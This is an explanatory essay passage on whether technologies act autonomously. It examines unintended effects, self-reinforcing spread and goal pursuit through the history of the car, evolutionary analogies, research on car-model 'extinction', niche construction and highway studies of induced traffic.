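# Can technologies become autonomous forces that shape the world beyond their designers' intent?

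## What does it mean for a technology to act on its own?

In the history and philosophy of technology, "autonomous technology" is the idea that machines and technical systems have escaped human control and follow a course of their own. Cars are a good first example because people clearly make every decision about them. Engineers design cars, firms build and sell them, governments license drivers and build roads, and each household decides whether to buy one. Yet few people would say that anyone chose the world that cars have produced, with highways through the middle of cities, exhaust fumes, and suburbs where people have to drive to buy milk. *Cars*, a 2015 essay by the physics writer Jennifer Coopersmith for Oxford University Press's blog, describes the car-society as having arisen "by evolution rather than by edict". Coopersmith also wonders whether cars spread by bending human society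 to their own ends.

Technologies often have results that nobody chose, but a machine with goals of its own would be very strange. It is easy to start with evidence of unchosen results and end up believing that the machine has goals.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner used the title phrase as a general label for every view that technology is somehow beyond human control. He also pointed out that "autonomous" is an odd word for technology, because it comes from politics and morals, where it means self-governing. Kant contrasted autonomy with heteronomy, in which an outside law rules the will. For technology, the outside law would presumably be human will, so to call a technology autonomous is to say that human will does not govern it, without saying what does, if anything.

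### The object and the system

The question is difficult partly because the word "technology" has broadened in meaning. Winner found that Webster's defined it narrowly in 1909 as industrial science, the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts, but by 1961 defined it as the totality of means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture. He thought everyday usage was already much broader than that. To distinguish the word's meanings, he divided it into apparatus (tools, machines, weapons), technique (skills and procedures), organization (factories, bureaucracies, research teams) and network (large systems that link people and apparatus over great distances).

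In *Technology*, the cultural historian Leo Marx (2010) wrote that hardly anyone used the word in its present sense before about 1900, and that it became popular only in the 1930s. He argued that it filled a gap because older words such as "machine" no longer fit. A spinning jenny was more or less a self-contained device. A railway needed a locomotive, but also track, bridges, stations and signals, a corporation with a great deal of capital, specialised engineering knowledge, a trained workforce on duty day and night, and institutional changes such as standard track gauges and time zones. The locomotive was a small but essential part of this system, yet people who call the railway a technology usually have the locomotive in mind. Marx called the concept hazardous because it lets people treat the whole arrangement as a single thing, which can then be mistaken for an agent of change in its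 own right.

An artefact is a single made object, such as a car or a plough. A sociotechnical system is a set of artefacts together with the people, firms, rules and infrastructure that keep them working. The sentence "the car rebuilt the city" is startling if "the car" means the artefact, since a parked car does nothing. It is much less startling if "the car" means the system, which includes road engineers, oil companies, legislators and several million drivers, because the sentence then partly means that people rebuilt the city. This distinction removes much of the apparent mystery, but it leaves open whether any of those people meant the city to turn out as it did.

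Forecasters can also overlook this distinction between an artefact and the system around it. Coopersmith says, without giving a reference, that the novelist H. G. Wells worked out that an aeroplane could fly but ruled out commercial aviation because it would burn far too much oil. If the story is right, Wells foresaw the aeroplane but not the worldwide business and politics of getting oil out of the ground.

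Technological determinism is a family of views holding that technology develops largely by its own logic and largely shapes society. "Hard" versions hold that once a technology arrives, its further development and social effects follow, with little room for human choice. "Soft" versions leave more room for choice because they accept that social conditions affect whether people adopt a technology and how they use it. A standard example of the hard version is Karl Marx's 1847 remark that the hand-mill brings a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists, although scholars still disagree about whether Marx was a determinist.

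Determinism and autonomy often appear together, but either can exist without the other. Suppose a government plans a dam for thirty years and gets exactly the flooded valley, cheap power and new towns it planned. The dam has thoroughly shaped a society, but it isn't autonomous. In *Autonomous Technology*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Winner's book, the philosopher Wha-Chul Son explains that someone can also believe in autonomous technology without believing that each device follows a fixed path. The belief concerns the drift of the whole technological system, so it is compatible with any degree of social influence on the shape of a particular device.

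### Three senses of autonomy

When people call a technology "autonomous," they can mean at least three things. This is a working division, and the labels are not standard terms in the field.

An *unintended effect* is a result that neither the designers nor the adopters of a technology aimed at. *Self-reinforcing spread* is growth in which each adoption makes further adoption more likely. *Goal pursuit* is choosing actions because they lead to an outcome, and changing them when circumstances change. These are ordered from weakest to strongest by how much each claim attributes to the technology itself, not by how much harm is at stake. For example, the effect of cars on the climate is enormous, but it belongs to the weakest category because it is an unintended effect.

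An everyday case shows that evidence for one sense of autonomy is little evidence for the next. The parents of a school class set up a group chat to share homework and pick-up times. A year later the teacher has stopped sending paper notes, and the one family without a smartphone doesn't hear that the date of the school trip has changed. Nobody wanted this to happen, so it is an unintended effect of the chat.

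The missed trip doesn't show that the chat spread by its own momentum, because it isn't evidence of why people joined. All thirty families may have signed up in the first week because the teacher asked them to, in which case the growth had an ordinary outside cause. To show that the spread reinforced itself, one would need evidence of when and why families joined, and it would have to show that some joined because others already had. For example, the late joiners might have disliked the chat but could no longer get the news anywhere else.

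Even if the evidence turns up, it doesn't show goal pursuit. If the parents drift away to a rival app, the old chat goes quiet and doesn't try another way of keeping them. The company behind the app may well try one, with reminders or a new feature, but then the goal belongs to the company's staff, who are part of the sociotechnical system, and the artefact is their means of pursuing it. The ambiguity of "technology" is most misleading here, because it lets people notice real goal pursuit somewhere in the system and credit it to the object.

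A rough test for whether something pursues a goal is whether it changes what it does when the usual route is blocked. A rumour spreads, and may spread faster the more people have heard it, but it doesn't switch to another method when something blocks it. A chess program does adjust. It picks moves because they lead towards a win, and picks different ones when the opponent replies. But its goal is exactly the one its programmers gave it, and playing well does not copy it onto other computers. So neither spreading nor pursuing a goal implies the other, and a writer who claims that a technology acts on its own in two of the three senses, or all three, has to argue for each.

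### Whose intent, and what counts as unintended

Saying that a technology has gone beyond its designers' intent requires knowing what the intent was and whose it was. The inventor's intent is a rather poor standard. Winner notes that Pascal, Leibniz and Babbage had no idea what later generations would do with calculating machines, and that Philo Farnsworth had only a very limited sense of television's social effects. If going beyond the inventor's plans were enough, almost every successful invention would count as autonomous, and the word would be useless for distinguishing among them.

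People other than a technology's designers also have intentions for it. A manufacturer wants sales, a government that builds a road may want trade, jobs or votes, and a user wants to get to work on time. An effect that the inventor never imagined may be exactly what a manufacturer or ministry wanted, and in that case the technology isn't acting on its own, because someone other than the inventor is directing it. The definition above therefore mentions adopters as well as designers, and "adopters" includes the firms and governments that build a technology into their plans. An unintended effect is one that none of these people aimed for.

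A case that Winner takes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto comes close to meeting that standard. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the Sevettijärvi region of Finland and used it for fishing trips. The Skolts, the area's reindeer herders, soon saw that snowmobiles would let them complete the yearly roundup in a single operation. They gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact, and the reindeer went wild. The herds then shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups physically strained pregnant females. Families who couldn't afford to buy and run the machines sold their animals, and some stopped herding altogether. A highly egalitarian society became hierarchical, almost overnight by Winner's account.

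The Skolts chose the snowmobile deliberately and for a good reason. Neither they nor the schoolteacher intended to create a class system, and it is hard to imagine that the manufacturer did. The snowmobile's spread may also have reinforced itself, because once the reindeer had gone wild, only an organised party on snowmobiles could round them up, which must have made life harder for any herder who wanted to keep using skis. Nothing in the story suggests that the snowmobile pursued a goal. Pelto thought that neither technology nor culture alone could explain what happened, since individual differences among the herders affected how each adapted.

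The story doesn't make clear whether anyone saw the trouble coming. An unintended consequence can still be foreseen, and the sociologist Robert Merton was careful to focus on unforeseen ones in his 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He was chiefly interested in formally organised action, because an organisation normally states its purpose, which can then be compared with the result. A highway department that promises to cure congestion, for example, has made a forecast. When thousands of commuters act separately, there is no such statement, and it is hardly surprising that nobody anticipates their combined effect.

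Merton gave several reasons why people fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions. They may not know enough, or finding out may take more time and effort than it seems worth. They may reason badly, most often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they don't consider other effects, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their basic values may require the action regardless of its consequences. A public prediction may also change what people do, making the prediction wrong. Merton also warned against equating unforeseen results with bad ones.

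Every item on Merton's list is a fact about people, so he could explain any number of unanticipated consequences without supposing that anything except human beings had acted. Even a long list of technological surprises is therefore not, by itself, evidence against the ordinary view that people are the only agents.

In his later work Merton used "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms, and most social scientists have done the same. This obscures an important class of effects that people don't intend but do foresee and accept. A doctor who prescribes a drug doesn't intend its side effects, but she knows about them and judges the cure to be worth it. Similarly, nobody sells or buys a car in order to kill someone, but everyone involved knows that cars will kill a great many people this year. Coopersmith remarks in the Oxford University Press essay that an equal death toll from almost any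 other source would cause public outrage. It would be misleading to describe road deaths as something that technology did without people's knowledge, because people knew about them and kept using cars.

Some effects fall between the unforeseeable and the accepted, because people could have foreseen them if anyone had checked. Winner's example is the rising noise of cities, which somebody could easily have predicted and limited before it became a danger to health. He calls such consequences "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom contained anything to prevent them. He argues that people introduce new technologies partly in the hope of benefits they can't yet name, and accept unknown harms in exchange. If he is right, some of what passes for runaway technology results from a continuing choice not to investigate its effects closely. That seems persuasive for noise but less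 so for the Skolts, who would have had to guess how a machine new to their herds would affect reindeer fertility.

Laws, wars and marriages have unintended effects, just as machines do, but people don't usually conclude that they are autonomous forces. Winner quotes a 2,500-year-old warning by the Athenian statesman Solon that nobody can tell how a thing will end once it has begun. Anyone who argues that technology in particular is autonomous therefore has to show more than that it has effects nobody intended or foresaw.

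### From Butler to AI

The idea that technology can act on its own is about as old as industrial machinery. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines", which suggested that machines were evolving much as animals had and would in time rule over people. In 1954 the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *La Technique* that the whole body of efficient methods now develops by its own rules, whatever people value. Langdon Winner replied in 1977 that technology is more adrift than self-governing, and that people let this happen by ignoring its politics. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe classified the various determinist claims and asked under what conditions each might hold. Current arguments about AI add a machine that Butler could only imagine, the AI agent, which is an AI system that takes a series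 of actions towards a goal, using tools, with little human direction of each step. People could speak of a steam engine's goals only figuratively, but one can test whether an AI agent literally pursues goals by blocking its route and watching what it does next.

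## How far is a car like an organism?

In the Oxford University Press essay, whose full title asks whether cars are a species, Coopersmith recalls the naturalist David Attenborough's suggestion that grass has "herded" elephants. Elephants destroy trees, which lets grassland spread. Coopersmith asks whether cars have "procreated and spread" in a similar way, with people in the elephants' place. In this analogy, car factories are birthing centres and petrol stations are a food-distribution system. People also use cars in courtship and to show status, so they would lose more than transport if they gave cars up.

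Elephants that eat grass also knock over trees. This happens to benefit the grass, but the elephants do it for their own reasons, and the grass doesn't literally herd them. If cars are like the grass, their spread reinforces itself because people drive for their own reasons, their driving leads to more roads and petrol stations, and these make a car more worth having. Coopersmith's suggestion that cars bend society "to their own ends" seems to give cars goals, which the comparison with grass doesn't support.

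Coopersmith also questions which thing is the organism. She decides that it can't be the car alone and proposes the "car-human". She adds that if robot-driven cars became common, the car-human would have split into a new species, and people might well wonder whose needs it served. The car-human is close to a sociotechnical system, so treating it as the organism makes the argument more plausible but less surprising.

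### Butler's clover and its descendants

People make cars, but that doesn't necessarily mean cars have no reproductive system. The argument comes from a fictional treatise on the danger of machines in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Red clover can't reproduce unless bumblebees carry its pollen, so the bees are part of its reproductive system. By the same reasoning, people could be part of the reproductive system of machines.

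A century later, the media theorist Marshall McLuhan also compared humans to bees. McLuhan (1964) described man as "the sex organs of the machine world", doing for machines what the bee does for plants, and added that man receives wealth in return.

Red clover shows that an organism can need another species to reproduce, but not that cars reproduce. A clover plant makes its own seeds, each containing the hereditary material for another clover, and needs the bee only to move the pollen. A car does none of the work of making another car. Workers and machine tools do it all in a car plant, following drawings and software kept in offices and on servers.

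Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, concedes in *Humans Are the Sex Organs of Technology*, a post on his blog The Technium, that no technology currently reproduces or sustains itself without people. He still claims that technology as a whole, which he calls the technium, has its own agenda, and he gives three reasons. First, a system can have its own agenda while depending on another system, as human minds depend on animal bodies. Second, technology is very young, and parents don't deny that a two-year-old has wants just because the child depends on them to survive. Third, technology is becoming less dependent on people, since computer chips already help to design chips and robots help to build robots.

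The first reason shows that dependence doesn't rule out an agenda, but not that technology has one. The comparison with a child assumes that technology wants things, which Kelly needs to prove, because we have plenty of evidence for this only in the case of the child. His positive evidence is a feedback loop in which technology makes people richer, richer people consume more, and consumption brings more technology. Kelly says that a system with its own agenda would develop this kind of loop. Perhaps it would, but a forest fire has such a loop too, since it dries out the wood ahead of it. The loop is therefore evidence that technology's spread reinforces itself, not that technology pursues goals, as Kelly claims.

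The computer scientist Edward Ashford Lee makes a more careful claim on his website, Plato and the Nerd. He starts from Richard Dawkins's idea of the meme, a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, and argues that technologies are another class of replicators, things that are copied with variations that affect how often they are copied again. Technologies "procreate or die", and he calls the resulting kinds "technospecies". His main examples are programs running on servers, which he thinks are more like living things than memes are. Wikipedia, for instance, responds to signals from outside, needs electricity, repairs some vandalism automatically and runs unattended for a while. It still depends on people in the long run, and Lee describes the relationship as a symbiosis in which each side has come to need the other. He attributes no purpose to the software beyond a tendency to propagate,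 which he says is also the closest thing biological evolution has to a purpose.

### A trait-by-trait comparison

Much of the disagreement comes from people switching between the single car and everything around it, so the table below compares each with organisms separately. The second column describes organisms in general, though there are exceptions.

| Trait | Organisms | A single car | The car system: cars, makers, drivers, roads |
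|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Use energy to move, grow and maintain themselves | Uses fuel or a battery to move, but not to maintain itself | People supply the fuel and do the repairs |
| Growth | Develop from a seed, egg or dividing cell | None; it leaves the factory full-sized and wears out | Can grow in vehicles, road length and workforce |
| Reproduction | Produce new organisms | None | Factories produce new cars |
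| Heredity | Pass genes to offspring | None; a dent or a new engine affects no later car | Engineers reuse designs, parts and tools in later models |
| Variation | Individuals differ, partly for genetic reasons | Does not apply to one object | Makers offer many different models |
| Selection | Some variants leave more offspring than others | Some cars last longer, but none leaves offspring | Buyers and regulators reward some designs, which makers then continue or copy |
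| Alteration of habitat | Common, and dramatic in some species | Slight: exhaust, noise, wear on the road | Very large |
| Goal pursuit | Clear in many animals, doubtful in plants | None in an ordinary car | Plenty among the people and firms, often at cross purposes; no evidence of a goal belonging to the whole |

A single car is not much like an organism. The closest similarity is in energy use, which Coopersmith emphasises by pointing out that a petrol car is a heat engine and loses most of its fuel's energy as waste heat. But a candle also burns fuel and gives off heat. Organisms differ in what they do with the energy. *The niche construction perspective*, an online guide by biologists who study how organisms alter their surroundings, cites the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's point that living things must keep doing work to preserve their own order. A car does no such work, and when it rusts,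 it relies on people to repair it.

The car system does much better because it includes the people who repair the cars, pass on the designs and have the goals. The middle rows of the table are more interesting because they may hold for car designs even if no car is anything like an animal. Biologists have a standard way to check whether they do.

### Do car designs evolve by natural selection?

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. As stated by Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, and slightly paraphrased, they are:

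1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations, so that fitness is heritable.

A population evolves while all three principles hold. Lewontin noted that they specify no particular mechanism of inheritance, and he allowed for cultural inheritance, so cars' lack of genes doesn't rule out their evolving in this sense. The principles don't require scarcity either. Even when two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, selection occurs if one divides faster than the other.

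Car designs clearly vary, and some last much longer and influence many more successors than others. Heredity is harder to judge. Engineers rarely start from nothing, and a new version of a family hatchback usually resembles the old one more than it resembles a lorry. That satisfies Lewontin's 1985 wording, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, which requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. His 1970 version requires the success of parents and offspring to be correlated. Descendants of best-selling designs probably sell better than average, but that could be because the same firm has the same dealers and advertising budget. To separate the design's effect from the firm's, we would need a family tree of designs with sales figures.

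Philosophers of biology distinguish the replicator, which is copied, from the interactor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines an interactor as an entity that meets its environment as a cohesive whole, causing some replicators to be copied more than others. For cars, the design is the replicator and the car on the road is the interactor. Until engineers notice the problem, later cars therefore inherit a badly placed fuel tank, because it is part of the design, but they don't inherit a dent.

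So car designs meet the conditions, with some doubt about the third, but this does little to show that they are autonomous. Recipes also meet the conditions, since they vary, cooks copy some more than others, and the copies resemble their originals, yet hardly anyone worries that cooking has escaped human control. Lewontin himself complained that biologists too readily credited selection at every level of life, from molecules to whole communities, when almost nobody had tested those interpretations directly.

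### Treating car models as species

In *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles*, Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 3,575 models of cars and trucks that 172 manufacturers produced in the United States between 1896 and 2014. They took the model names and production years from the parts finder on eBay Motors. They treated the first year of a model's production as its origin and the last as its extinction, much as a palaeontologist treats the first and last fossils of a species. They counted a model as one lineage for as long as its maker kept the name, however much the car changed, so marketing decisions in effect set the boundaries between species.

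They then fitted a birth–death model, which treats origins and extinctions as random events. It has two rates, $\lambda$ for new models and $\mu$ for lost ones, each counted per existing model per year, and an algorithm looks for the years in which the rates shifted. To find out what drove the changes, they let each rate depend on some outside quantity $\tau$, for example

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0 \exp(\gamma_\lambda \tau(t)),$$

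where $\gamma_\lambda$ measures how strongly the rate follows that quantity. They tried three candidates for $\tau$: the price of oil, the yearly change in gross domestic product, and the number of car models on the market, which stood in for competition.

The origination and extinction rates of car models both fell roughly fourfold over the period. The origination rate shifted around 1933 and 1984, and the extinction rate around 1935 and 1960. Since the 1980s, American manufacturers have dropped models faster than they have introduced them. At the most recent rates, 0.103 and 0.118, about ten new models would appear and about twelve would disappear each year for every hundred on sale. Surviving models tend to last longer than they used to. The number of models on the market explained the changes far better than oil prices or economic growth did.

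Gjesfjeld and colleagues also studied 47 plug-in hybrid and electric car models produced worldwide since 1996. New ones were appearing about twice as fast as old ones were disappearing, and the team forecast a dramatic diversification over the following three to four decades. But the data on electric cars alone slightly favoured a model in which crowding had no effect. To get a forecast that eventually levelled off, the team assumed crowding would affect electric cars as strongly as it had affected petrol ones.

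The Los Angeles Times' *From Duryea to Tesla, cars have evolved much like Darwin's finches* (2016) is fairly typical of how such work reaches the public. Darwin's finches are famous for having diverged from a common ancestor, but Gjesfjeld and colleagues' method doesn't test whether car models did anything similar. They list as an advantage that it needs no family trees, only the assumption that new variants come from the existing pool. They also say it suits any cultural record with first and last appearances, which would presumably include records of restaurants opening and closing. A good fit shows that car models appear and disappear in statistically regular ways, but it can't show that one model descends from another or that anything resembling natural selection shaped them.

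The finding about competition also needs some care. When more models were on sale, makers launched proportionally fewer new ones, as one would expect from competition. But in the best-fitting version of the analysis they also withdrew proportionally fewer, whereas crowding should make models disappear faster. Gjesfjeld and colleagues point to the theory of dominant designs, in which experiments become rarer and more expensive once a few designs are established. That could explain both trends, but it is an explanation about companies and their costs. *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* treats the firm, not the car, as what is born and inherits. The American industry had more than 200 producers during its first fifteen years and shrank to an oligopoly dominated by three, even though the market was growing strongly.

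Researchers have also used machines to study how organisms evolve. The University of Kansas' *Extinction of steam locomotives derails assumptions about biological evolution* (2023) describes how the palaeontologists Bruce Lieberman and Luke Strotz used the replacement of steam engines to study competitive exclusion, the idea that one species can drive another extinct by outcompeting it. They chose locomotives because the fossil record rarely has enough detail to verify the idea. Lieberman said it is really hard to see any evidence that competition plays a big role in evolution. If he is right, though plenty of biologists would disagree, cars differ from living things in that competition has been prominent in their history.

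### Engineering a habitat

Organisms also change the places where they live. The comparison looks more promising here, since few things have changed the landscape as much as cars and roads. In 1994 the ecologists Clive Jones, John Lawton and Moshe Shachak introduced the term "ecosystem engineer" for organisms whose changes significantly affect other species. *The niche construction perspective* defines them as organisms that modify their physical surroundings and so regulate the resources or energy available in an ecosystem. The beaver is the textbook case, because its dam turns a stream into a lake and changes which plants and animals can live there.

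Under the definition, an ecosystem engineer must be an organism, but it need not intend the change or benefit from it. A motorway alters the habitat of other species. Cars are the reason for the motorway and its main users, but surveyors and construction crews built it, so the ecosystem engineers are people.

Niche construction is a related idea from evolutionary biology, and a more demanding one. Laland and Sterelny (2006), in *Seven Reasons (Not) to Neglect Niche Construction*, explain it with the beaver again. The lake changes the animal's food, its exposure to predators and much else, so it changes which beavers do well. Families may maintain a dam for decades, and young beavers therefore inherit both their parents' genes and a lake. Biologists call this second legacy an "ecological inheritance". *The niche construction perspective* gives three criteria, which come from a 2014 paper by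 Blake Matthews and colleagues:

1. An organism significantly modifies environmental conditions.
2. The modification influences the selection pressures on some recipient, which may be the same species or another.
3. The recipient shows a detectable evolutionary response that the modification caused.

The first two criteria establish that niche construction is taking place, and the third that it has affected evolution. People who drive and build roads easily meet the first. Field biologists have studied whether they meet the other two for the animals that live beside roads. Car designs can also be treated as the recipient. A low sports car is more practical on tarmac than on a farm track, so paving the roads changes which designs sell. Roads outlast the cars on them, much as a dam outlasts a beaver. If this counts as niche construction, it is a cultural version, in which the evolutionary response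 is a change in what firms make.

Richard Dawkins objected in 2004 that niche-construction theorists conflate two different things. Nearly every organism changes its environment, if only by breathing and leaving waste. Dawkins thought "construction" should be kept for cases such as the beaver's dam, where genes that cause better building survive better because of what their carriers build, and that everything else should be called niche changing. Uller and Helantera (2017) list him among several biologists who passionately rejected the claim that niche construction alters the structure of evolutionary theory. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *On Niche Construction and Extended Evolutionary Theory*, also found the concept too broad. He observed that when one species alters the surroundings of another that was already well adapted, the second species will probably end up less well adapted,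 and he suggested restricting the term to organisms that alter their own environment.

Defenders of the theory reply that by-products can redirect evolution as much as adaptations can, so a theory that leaves them out is incomplete. *The niche construction perspective* adds that very little of what people do to their environment is a biological adaptation, because most of it depends on learned knowledge, so Dawkins's narrower category would exclude nearly all of it. Laland and Sterelny use mathematical models to answer the worry that the feedback is too complicated to study. In some of these models, a population keeps evolving in its original direction for several generations after the activity that started the change has stopped, because the altered environment is still there. They give the example of earthworms, which change the soil over many generations and so change the selection on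 later earthworms.

The defenders seem right that unplanned changes matter, and anyone interested in the effects of cars should care about exhaust as well as roads. But Dawkins's distinction is the one that bears on whether cars have remade the world *for themselves*. On his test, a design must gain an advantage over its rivals from the surroundings it brings about. Most roads fail this test, because a road that owners of one make have lobbied for carries every other make equally well. Petrol stations are a better candidate, since they help petrol cars and do nothing for electric ones. But people built the stations to sell petrol, and it isn't clear what a biological explanation would add to that.

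### Foresight, borrowing and copying

Engineers have foresight, which evolution lacks. A car maker can crash a prototype into a wall and, if the result is bad, change the design before anyone buys the car. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* Lee discusses at length, gave a Darwinian account of culture but regarded computer technology as the opposite, "top-down intelligent design". His example was a lift controller, whose engineer has anticipated every contingency.

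Lee answers that a lift controller is unusually simple. People assembled the internet and a bank's software over decades from older parts, with many failures along the way, and nobody designed either as a whole. In *Are We Losing Control?*, he describes software engineers as "agents of mutation" and uses "digital creationism" to mean the belief that every feature of a technology comes from a deliberate human decision. He borrows an illustration from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote in 1908 about the fishing boats of Brittany. One could say that the sea shapes these boats, because each is a copy of another and a badly made one sinks before anybody can copy it.

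Car designs still meet Lewontin's conditions when engineers plan them, because the conditions don't specify where variation comes from. But foresight changes what selection can explain. In Alain's story, the boats would improve even if the boatbuilder understood nothing. Cars have crumple zones largely because engineers worked out what happens in a collision, so the survival of better-selling cars isn't the main cause. Lee's answer works better at a larger scale. Engineers can foresee how a bumper and perhaps a whole car will behave, but nobody can foresee what a hundred million cars will do to a country. That is the sensible reading of Coopersmith's phrase about evolution rather than edict. It doesn't justify Lee's conclusion in *Are We Losing Control?* that "we never had control". He goes on to recommend steering technology with incentives and penalties, which people can only do if they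 have some control.

Designers also borrow from other technologies. Two animal species that have separated seldom exchange genes again, whereas a firm can take a braking system from aircraft and a touchscreen from telephones and put both into next year's car. A diagram of cars' ancestry would therefore look more like a net than a tree. Bacteria also swap genes and still evolve, so borrowing doesn't rule out evolution. But it does make a car's parentage unclear, which makes it harder to tell whether cars meet Lewontin's third condition. The individual part may be a better replicator than the car, since an airbag passes from model to model with much less change than the models themselves. Butler made a similar point in *Erewhon*, where a treatise describes a complicated machine as more like a city or society whose members each breed true than a single thing.

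The remaining objection is that cars can't copy themselves. The usual reply is that viruses can't either, since they need the machinery of a living cell. Lewontin describes an even simpler case, from experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues. They put a single molecule of RNA into a solution with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. Copying errors produced mutants, and under some conditions the mutants took over. With an inhibitor in the mixture, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double, while a resistant mutant took only 2.0. The RNA evolved even though the experimenters had supplied all of the copying machinery, so evolution by natural selection doesn't require self-copying. Cars still differ from the RNA, which was the template for its own copies and which the enzyme copied automatically. A car isn't the template for the next car, and a board of directors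 can decide to stop production.

Domesticated species are a closer match. Lee points to wheat, maize, chickens and dogs, which people have bred with some foresight and for their own purposes, but which still evolved. Modern maize is an especially good example because its kernels stay on the cob, so it can hardly spread unless someone plants it. If maize evolved under human care, the fact that people make cars is little reason to think car designs couldn't have evolved too.

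This is probably the best defence of the comparison, but it gives up most of what made the comparison alarming. A field of maize is fully alive and has a long evolutionary history, yet the farmer can still decide to grow something else, so a technology could closely resemble an organism and remain under human control. The comparison holds better for car designs than for cars. People copy, vary and discard designs in a process that roughly satisfies the conditions for natural selection, and the surroundings they build for cars may in turn favour more cars. This process doesn't require cars to want anything. Nor does it show whether people could have stopped, as the farmer can, or whether each road and suburb made stopping harder. That depends on who built the roads, what they were trying to do and what alternatives they had.

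## Who or what rebuilt American cities around the car?

In 1910, most people in American cities treated the street as a public space for walkers, pushcart sellers, streetcar passengers and children at play. By 1930 most accepted, some grudgingly, that busy streets were mainly for motor vehicles. In the decades after 1950, governments built highways through the cities and many residents moved out. There are two broad explanations. One is that the spread of cars reinforced itself, because every household that bought a car made life a little harder for those without one, and nobody had to plan the result. The other is that car makers, motor clubs, planners and governments wanted cities to suit cars and worked hard to make them so.

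### How the spread could feed itself

The first explanation depends on a feedback loop with four steps:

1. As more people own cars, they want wider roads and places to park, and councils and shopkeepers provide them.
2. Roads and parking take up land, and fast travel makes cheap land farther out more useful, so homes, shops and workplaces spread apart.
3. People can walk to fewer places, and each streetcar or bus stop has fewer passengers within reach, so transit companies cut services.
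4. Households that used to manage without a car now need one, which leads back to step 1.

Suppose a grocer closes his corner shop and opens a bigger one with parking on the main road, because most of his customers drive. A neighbour who would rather have kept walking to the old shop buys a car. When the next grocer decides where to build, he has one more driver to consider, although neither the neighbour nor the first grocer was trying to change the town.

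In *The 'System' of Automobility*, the sociologist John Urry (2004) treated cars, drivers, roads and petrol supplies as a single system that reproduces itself. He called it "autopoietic", a word biologists coined for living cells, which make the parts they need to go on existing. In his account, early events narrowed the later options, a pattern known as path dependence, and the car system then expanded across the world. He didn't think it had to last forever, and he considered whether small changes in factories, test sites and cities might lead beyond the twentieth-century car.

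Urry's account closely resembles the comparison between cars and organisms, and it has a similar weakness. Calling a system self-reproducing doesn't establish how strong each link is, and a loop with one weak link may soon stop. Economists have measured some of the links.

### More road, more traffic

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, compared 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003 to find out how much extra driving new roads bring. They started from the equation

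$$\ln Q_{it} = A_0 + \rho \ln R_{it} + A_1 X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $Q_{it}$ is the total distance vehicles drive on the interstate highways of city $i$ in year $t$, and $R_{it}$ is the length of those highways multiplied by their number of lanes. $X_{it}$ stands for other features of the city, such as its population, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ for factors the economists couldn't observe. They wanted to estimate $\rho$, the elasticity of driving with respect to road. If $\rho$ is 1, 10% more road causes 10% more driving.

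A simple comparison of cities will exaggerate the effect of highways on driving if officials build them where they expect driving to grow, and understate it if officials build them to prop up declining cities. Duranton and Turner therefore estimated $\rho$ in three ways. Two of them were comparing cities with one another, which gave 0.86, and comparing each city's changes over ten years, which gave 1.00.

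For the third estimate, Duranton and Turner looked for things that had influenced how much highway a city got but had no other connection with how much its residents drive today: a 1947 plan for the interstates, the railway network of 1898 and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. An explorer looking for an easy way from San Antonio to El Paso in 1849 can't have been anticipating modern commuters, but highways often follow such routes. After adjusting for population and geography, they got 1.03, which they considered their most defensible figure. The explorers' routes alone gave 0.75, with a wide margin of error.

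Suppose a city has 1,000 lane-kilometres of highway, on which vehicles cover 8 million kilometres a day. The average lane carries 8,000 vehicles a day. The city then adds 10% more road, bringing the total to 1,100 lane-kilometres. If people drove no more than before, each lane would carry about 7,270 vehicles a day and traffic would move faster. But faster traffic makes driving more attractive, so some people take trips they would have skipped, and some hauliers send their lorries through the city. Once total driving has also risen by 10%, to 8.8 million kilometres a day, each lane carries 8,000 vehicles again and is as congested as before.

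In general, traffic per lane varies with $R^{\rho-1}$, which doesn't change when $\rho = 1$. Even if $\rho$ were only 0.75, each lane would carry about 7,800 vehicles, and roughly three-quarters of the relief would disappear. The new road doesn't cure the congestion, but it still has some use because people presumably value the extra trips.

Duranton and Turner also estimated where the extra traffic came from. They attributed 19–29% of it to trucks, 9–39% to more driving by households, 5–21% to people moving to the city, and at most 10% to drivers switching from other roads. These shares account for nearly all of the increase only if each is at the top of its range. Because some of the extra traffic comes from trucks and new residents, induced traffic isn't the same as car dependence. A 10% larger interstate network increased household driving by only about 1%.

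The result is strong evidence that roads bring traffic, but it doesn't explain why Americans drive so much. In the average metropolitan area, interstate lane mileage grew by about 12% between 1983 and 2003, while driving on those interstates more than doubled. If driving grows in proportion to lane mileage, the new lanes account for only about 12 percentage points of that increase. The rest must have had other causes, and rising population, incomes and car ownership are obvious candidates.

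The evidence for step 1 of the loop is weaker. Duranton and Turner concluded that officials assigned roads to cities with little or no regard for existing traffic and, if anything, gave more interstate to places with less demand for travel. So, at least for these highways in these decades, there is little sign that heavy traffic brought more road.

### Highways and the central city

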